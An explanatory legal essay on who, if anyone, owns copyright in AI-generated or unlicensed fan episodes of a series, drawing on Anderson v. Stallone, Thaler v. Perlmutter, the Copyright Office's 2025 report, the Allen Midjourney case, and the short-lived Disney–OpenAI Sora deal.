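The owner of a series who proves that a new episode infringes can ask a court to stop its distribution, award damages and sometimes order the destruction of copies. But the U.S. Copyright Act does not give the owner the copyright in what the infringer added, even when the episode is full of the owner's characters. The infringer usually has no copyright in those additions either, and a neural network cannot have one, so parts of a generated episode may belong to nobody.

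### What happens to an infringer's additions

The maker of a licensed sequel can own the new material in it. Under section 103(a) of the U.S. Copyright Act, someone who uses a protected work unlawfully gets no copyright in any part of the new work that draws on it. According to the House committee's report, an unauthorised translation of a novel gets no copyright at all. But the owner of a poetry anthology can still sue someone who copies the whole book, even if one of the poems is in it without permission.

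Timothy Anderson, who wrote the unsolicited *Rocky IV* treatment, argued that even if he had infringed, he still owned the parts he had made up and could sue Sylvester Stallone for copying them. Judge William Keller of the Central District of California found the committee's explanation "muddled", because it also said that parts of a work that do not use the earlier one keep their protection, so he relied on the committee's examples instead. A publisher can remove one poem from an anthology, but Rocky and his friends appeared throughout the treatment, so no part of it had copyright. Keller added that even if section 103(a) were read more generously, Anderson could not sue the person whose work he had infringed.

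Anderson would have lost his copyright claim anyway, because Stallone's film was not substantially similar to the treatment and Stallone had told reporters about a fight with a Russian before Anderson wrote it. But Keller let Anderson's contract claims continue, because Anderson said the studio's president had promised to pay him if the studio used his work. A fan who pitches an episode to a studio may therefore have a contract to enforce, even without a copyright in the episode.

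Two federal appeals courts had already assumed in passing that an unlicensed derivative work gets no copyright. Keller's ruling does not bind other judges, and one of them might protect a part that really is separable, such as an original song over the closing credits. The rule also applies only to unlawful use. In 2015 the Second Circuit upheld the copyright in a stage parody of the film *Point Break* because the parody was fair use. If a parody of *Low Tide Ferry* were fair use, its writer could likewise own the new jokes.

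### Why the network is not an author

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built a program he called the Creativity Machine. In 2019 he applied to register copyright in a picture it had generated, naming the program as the sole author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal because the Copyright Act requires a human author.

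Judge Patricia Millett based the requirement of a human author on the Copyright Act and did not decide whether the Constitution also requires one. Under the Act, copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, an author's widow, widower or children can exercise some rights after the author dies, and a transfer of ownership needs a signature. These rules make little sense for a program, and wherever the Act mentions machines it treats them as tools. Millett did not make any single rule a test of authorship, since a person without children can be an author.

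Thaler also argued that he owned the picture as the program's employer, under the rule on works made for hire. The trial judge had rejected this because the program never had a copyright to pass on. An AI company or a studio that called its model an employee would presumably fail for the same reason.

On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The denial leaves the lower court's ruling in place but does not endorse it.

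The ruling also does not address the most common situation, in which a person tells the model what to make. Thaler had insisted to the Copyright Office that the program worked on its own. He argued only later that he was the author because he had built and used it, and the judges held that he had raised this too late.

### How much a prompt counts

The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in its January 2025 report on AI-generated works that people can use AI as a tool without losing copyright. It also concluded that, with current technology, a prompt alone gives them too little control over the result for copyright. One of its examples was a picture of a cat in a robe. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report* (2025), the prompt had not specified the cat's breed, pose or expression, the clothes under the robe, or the out-of-place human hand in the picture.

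The Office also rejected the argument that revising a prompt many times makes the user an author. Jason Allen is challenging that view in a federal court in Colorado. His picture "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial" won a digital art prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He had made it with Midjourney, using at least 624 prompts, and then edited it in Photoshop. The Office offered to register his edits if he excluded the generated image from his claim, but he refused.

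The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) compares Allen to a client in a 1989 case who told programmers what her company's software should do. The Ninth Circuit did not consider her an author. A customer who gave a printer detailed instructions for combining several maps could be an author, because the printer only carried them out. Midjourney does much more than carry out instructions. The Office found that most of the visible detail in Allen's picture came from the model's training data and the random noise it starts with.

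According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art*, Allen replies that the Office is applying a double standard, since photographers get copyright even when chance affects the picture. That is a fair point about street photography, where nobody controls who walks into the frame. But a photographer's choices of position, lens and moment each determine something visible, whereas most of a prompt's words leave the details to the model. The gap is narrowing, because someone who gives a video generator a storyboard, reference images and instructions for every shot has far more control than Allen had in 2022. The Office limited its conclusion to the technology available at the time.

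Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) described the case as ongoing in July. Frankfurt Kurnit expects it to produce the first ruling on how much human direction is enough for copyright. Courts elsewhere may be more generous to users. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court held that a man owned the copyright in a picture he had generated with Stable Diffusion, because his prompts and settings reflected his own choices.

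The Office's view may help the studios against Midjourney, which says that its subscribers make the pictures. If subscribers determine so little of what appears, it is harder to treat the company as a passive supplier of equipment. Who authored a picture and who copied it are still separate questions, since someone who presses the button on a photocopier makes a copy without being its author.

### A fan's episode and the studio's episode

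Suppose a fan types one paragraph asking for Brack and Pim to cater a wedding at a lighthouse, and the model adds a lighthouse keeper, a puffin with a lantern strapped to his head. The studio can stop the video because it owns Brack and Pim, but it gets no copyright in the puffin. The fan gets none either, because the video uses the studio's characters unlawfully and because, in the Copyright Office's view, the model determined what the puffin looks like. If the fan had written a full script, the dialogue would be human-authored, but the unlawful use of the studio's characters would still prevent the fan from getting copyright in it.

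The AI company cannot change this in its terms of service. OpenAI's terms, for example, give users whatever rights the company has in an output, "if any". The company has no rights in Brack, and probably none in the puffin.

Under copyright law, the studio could put the puffin in its next season without paying the fan. A rival could use him too, if it left out everything that belongs to the show. And if someone else posted the fan's video and earned money from it, the studio could sue but the fan could not.

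The cartoon about railway hedgehogs borrows only the show's style, which copyright does not protect, so section 103(a) does not affect it. But its maker owns only what a person contributed. That would include a script the maker wrote or a hedgehog the maker drew and uploaded, if it is still recognisable in the video.

If the studio generates the wedding episode itself, Brack and Pim stay protected, because their copyright comes from the earlier episodes. Under section 103(b), the copyright in a derivative work covers only the new material and does not affect the rights in the old. Staff writers' dialogue and an editor's creative arrangement of the shots are also protected. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) quotes the Copyright Office as saying that a film with AI-generated backgrounds or special effects can have copyright as a whole, even if those elements cannot have it separately.

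The studio's claim is again weakest for the puffin. If a one-line prompt produced his design, a rival could probably copy the drawing, though not the dialogue a writer gave him. The studio can avoid this by having an artist design him first, because the Copyright Office accepts that people keep their rights in their own work when it is perceptible in an output. That is cheap enough for main characters, but a studio might not do it for crowds and scenery.

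An American owner must register the episode before suing, and the Office requires applicants to exclude AI-generated material from their claims if there is more than a trivial amount of it. This is not a serious obstacle, since the Office has registered thousands of works made using AI, according to the government's brief. But a studio that knowingly hid the AI-generated parts could lose its registration.

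Machine-made changes to a character could also matter decades later. Arthur Conan Doyle's estate kept rights in whatever the last Sherlock Holmes stories added to the character. If a model redesigned Brack without enough human input, the redesign would have no copyright of its own that could last after the first season's expired.

### Who can say yes

Making a new episode lawfully requires permission from whoever holds the right to make derivative works, which may be split among several owners. If the series adapts a comic book, for example, the comic's copyright owner may have to agree too. An exclusive licence must be in writing and signed. State laws and union contracts may protect an actor's face and voice, which copyright does not cover, so live-action series are harder to license than cartoons.

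A licence can also settle what happens to fans' additions. In 2025 Fable, the maker of Showrunner, was discussing a deal with Disney under which Disney would have kept full ownership. But a contract cannot create copyright in material that has no human author; it can only stop the people who signed it from using that material.

### Sora 2 and the Disney deal

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, along with an app for sharing its clips. Users quickly filled the app with characters from *South Park*, *Rick and Morty* and other series. Copyright owners had to ask OpenAI if they wanted their characters blocked. American law instead requires anyone who wants to use a copyrighted character to get permission first, unless an exception such as fair use applies.

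The policy lasted only a few days. On 3 October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that owners would get more detailed control over their characters, closer to an opt-in system. He also said OpenAI wanted to share revenue with owners who allowed their characters to appear. The head of the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios, responded that preventing infringement was OpenAI's responsibility, not the owners'.

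Disney, which was already suing Midjourney and MiniMax, announced a deal with OpenAI on 11 December. Gizmodo's *Disney Says It Will Find Ways to Peddle Slop Elsewhere* (2026) reports that the licence was for three years, and Mediaweek's *Disney stomps on OpenAI deal after Sora shutdown* reports that it covered more than 200 characters. The licence did not cover actors' faces or voices. Disney expected fans to start generating videos in early 2026 and planned to show a selection on Disney+. It also agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

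On 24 March 2026, six months after launching the Sora app, OpenAI said it was discontinuing Sora and winding down its partnership with Disney. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to simplify its product range, and that the deal had been entirely in stock warrants, with no cash licence fee. Disney dropped its investment but said it would "continue to engage with AI platforms", according to ScreenHub's *Disney exits major deal with OpenAI following sudden closure of Sora*.

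Lionsgate, which produced *Mad Men*, had already agreed in September 2024 to let Runway train a custom model on its films and shows for use by Lionsgate's own filmmakers. That licence covered training, whereas Disney's let the public generate its characters.

### What a failed deal shows about market harm

Disney's agreement may help the studios in court even though it collapsed. Before December 2025, an AI company could argue that no major studio sold the public the right to generate its characters, so there was no normal licensing market to harm. Disney then agreed to license Mickey Mouse for that use, so an unlicensed picture of Mickey now looks more like a lost sale.

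Midjourney could object that Disney signed the deal six months after suing, which makes it weaker evidence of what studios normally do. It could also object that the payment in warrants, tied to a large investment, makes it hard to work out what the characters were worth. Its least convincing objection would be that the partnership ended after about three months, because OpenAI closed the whole product, which is weak evidence of whether other companies would pay for the characters. The documents that Disney must give Midjourney about its own plans for AI-generated videos should be better evidence of whether Disney still wants this business.

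The deal gives less support to a claim over training, because permission to generate Mickey does not show that a working market exists for copying millions of clips to train a general-purpose model. The distinction hardly matters for a single-series model, since a company that wants to train on *Low Tide Ferry* to sell new episodes would need both permissions from the same studio.
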